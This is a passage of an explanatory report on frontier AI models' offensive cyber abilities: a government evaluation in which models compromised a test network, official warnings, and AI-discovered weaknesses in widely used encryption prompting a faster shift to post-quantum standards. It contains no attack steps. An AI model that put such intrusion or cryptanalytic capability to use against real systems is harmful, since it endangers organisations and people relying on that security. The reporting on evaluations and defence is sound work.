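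Finally, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. The extra access weakens the comparison with an intruder who begins with none, though an intruder who buys an employee's stolen password also begins with some. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failure suggests that the extra access alone was not enough to compromise the network.

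These conditions made the attack easier than it would have been against a company with the same defenses and an alert security staff. But many companies have neither, and a hospital with unsupported software and nobody watching the network at night may be an easier target than Zero Energy. At the median cost, an attacker could make 100 attempts for under $17,000.

### The NCSC's statement

In a post by Peter Haigh published on the day of the results, the NCSC described "a major step change" in AI's offensive ability and wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reported that the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience now. For a company, that could mean checking whether a recovery plan that assumes an intruder needs weeks to cross its network still works if the intruder needs 15 hours.

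Clayton had also spoken of "a step change in technology" nine days earlier. The NCSC had better public evidence for the claim, because one model had failed every attempt and its successors had passed every attempt that was completed.

A week before its December statement, the NCSC had found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting. The two statements are about different models, because criminals in the autumn mostly used cheap open models or resold access, while AISI was testing one of the world's strongest models before its release. The December statement is therefore a forecast about attacks, and it will come true only if criminals or governments get similar models before organizations improve their defenses.

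### How encryption depends on hard problems

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A customer and a bank that have never met can agree on a key, even if others are listening, by using a calculation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes trial and error. RSA, one of the two main systems on the web, uses factors about 300 digits long.

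The other main system uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. A computer can quickly add a point to itself a secret number of times, but working out that number from the result should take impossibly long. Both systems also produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. Someone who could forge a signature could pass off malicious code as an official update.

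Cryptographers trust these problems mainly because many people have looked for good shortcuts and found none. They call a system "broken" if any attack is faster than the design is supposed to allow, so a broken system may still be safe in practice. P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to defeat. Suppose an attacker has a billion computers that each perform a billion steps a second, and can use either of two shortcuts of different strengths.

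| Steps needed | Time for the attack |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> (no shortcut) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | About 40,000 years |
| 2<sup>80</sup> | About 14 days |

Either shortcut would count as a break, but only the stronger one would let anyone read a message.

A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The US standards institute NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematical problems. Several use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, as on graph paper, but extremely hard in hundreds.

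### The weaknesses found by unreleased models

AI had made progress against encryption before December. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once two computers have agreed on a key. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK ran in a few hours, so anyone with the code could check that it worked. He noted that claims of a modest speedup are harder to verify, even with computer-checked proofs, because an expert must confirm that the computer proved the right statement.

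In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying encryption that people rely on now. These weaknesses have always existed and are not programming mistakes that a quick patch could correct. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

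They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common encryption. Both will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and will finish the most critical ones sooner.

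The secrecy left others to guess which systems are weak. Soghoian (2026) collected the main theories in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* before the companies spoke. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from government guidance that someone had found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. However, the news site Bloomingbit summarized a *Financial Times* report as saying that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Elliptic curves are the most likely candidate, but no one has confirmed this publicly.

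Experts quoted on December 3 in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies have since confirmed weaknesses, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), the statement strongly suggests that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

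Keeping the methods secret makes sense, because thieves could use a published attack long before most system owners could change their encryption. It is harder to justify withholding the names of the algorithms, because a hospital with two technicians needs to know which systems to replace first, although rival researchers would also learn where to look. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. If two American laboratories could find weaknesses separately within a few months, a foreign laboratory may not need many hints.

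These findings are the best evidence that AI can add new techniques to cyber operations as well as combine old ones. But they came from well-funded researchers with unreleased models, and there is no public evidence that an attacker has used anything similar.

### Moving to post-quantum encryption

On December 2, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA told owners of the most sensitive US government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. NSA (2026) advised them to list every place where they use vulnerable encryption, decide which systems matter most and start replacing the encryption. It also advised them to make sure that new equipment has enough memory and processing power for later changes. Some devices check their startup software with a signature method fixed in the hardware, so their owners may have to replace the whole device.

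In its guidance, the NSA also tells operators to remove several common methods that it does not approve, though it does not say that anyone has broken them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that RSA with 3,072-bit keys may serve as a stopgap. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

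The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC also saw no immediate threat.

Owners have a reason to hurry even if a practical attack is years away. The NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If medical records must stay secret for ten years and an attack becomes practical in 2038, any sent with the old encryption after 2028 will become readable too soon. A hospital that switches in 2027 will have no such records, while one that switches in 2035 will have seven years of them.

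Changing encryption methods too quickly is also risky, because both ends of a connection must support the new method. A bank that switches off the old one too early will lock out customers with older phones. Soghoian warned that hurried changes could take important systems down and cited the November ground stop as an example of the disruption network changes can cause.

The new mathematics may also prove weaker than people hope. On November 30, Anthropic published other research on lattices and said it had lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, though outside cryptographers saw no threat to systems in use. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. The sensible response, as Otto (2026) argued in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, is to build systems whose owners can change algorithms easily. An owner who replaces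 one fixed method with another may have to repeat the same expensive work.

### The response from Clayton's offices

On December 2, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Clayton was leading on an acting basis, issued a joint statement with the NSA and CISA in the agencies' names, not his own. According to the text published by the NSA, the agencies said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected encryption. That wording does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat. In separate advice the same day, the NSA said that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

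In their joint statement, the agencies called AI "Super Intelligence" and described it as the most significant and rapid technological change since the Industrial Revolution. They promised to work with AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators to prepare for criminals and adversaries who have the same tools. This continues the voluntary approach of Clayton's task force.

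The official deadlines are less urgent than the advice. President Trump's June executive order gives agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to finish everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish at least two and a half years before the 2030 deadline. NIST has said it will soon publish a faster schedule for retiring the old standards.

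Soghoian also asked whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, had already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret for spying. There is no public evidence that it did. The government has a process for weighing the value of keeping a flaw secret against public safety, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Clayton, whose jobs involve both sides of that choice, could press for a rule that covers such attacks.
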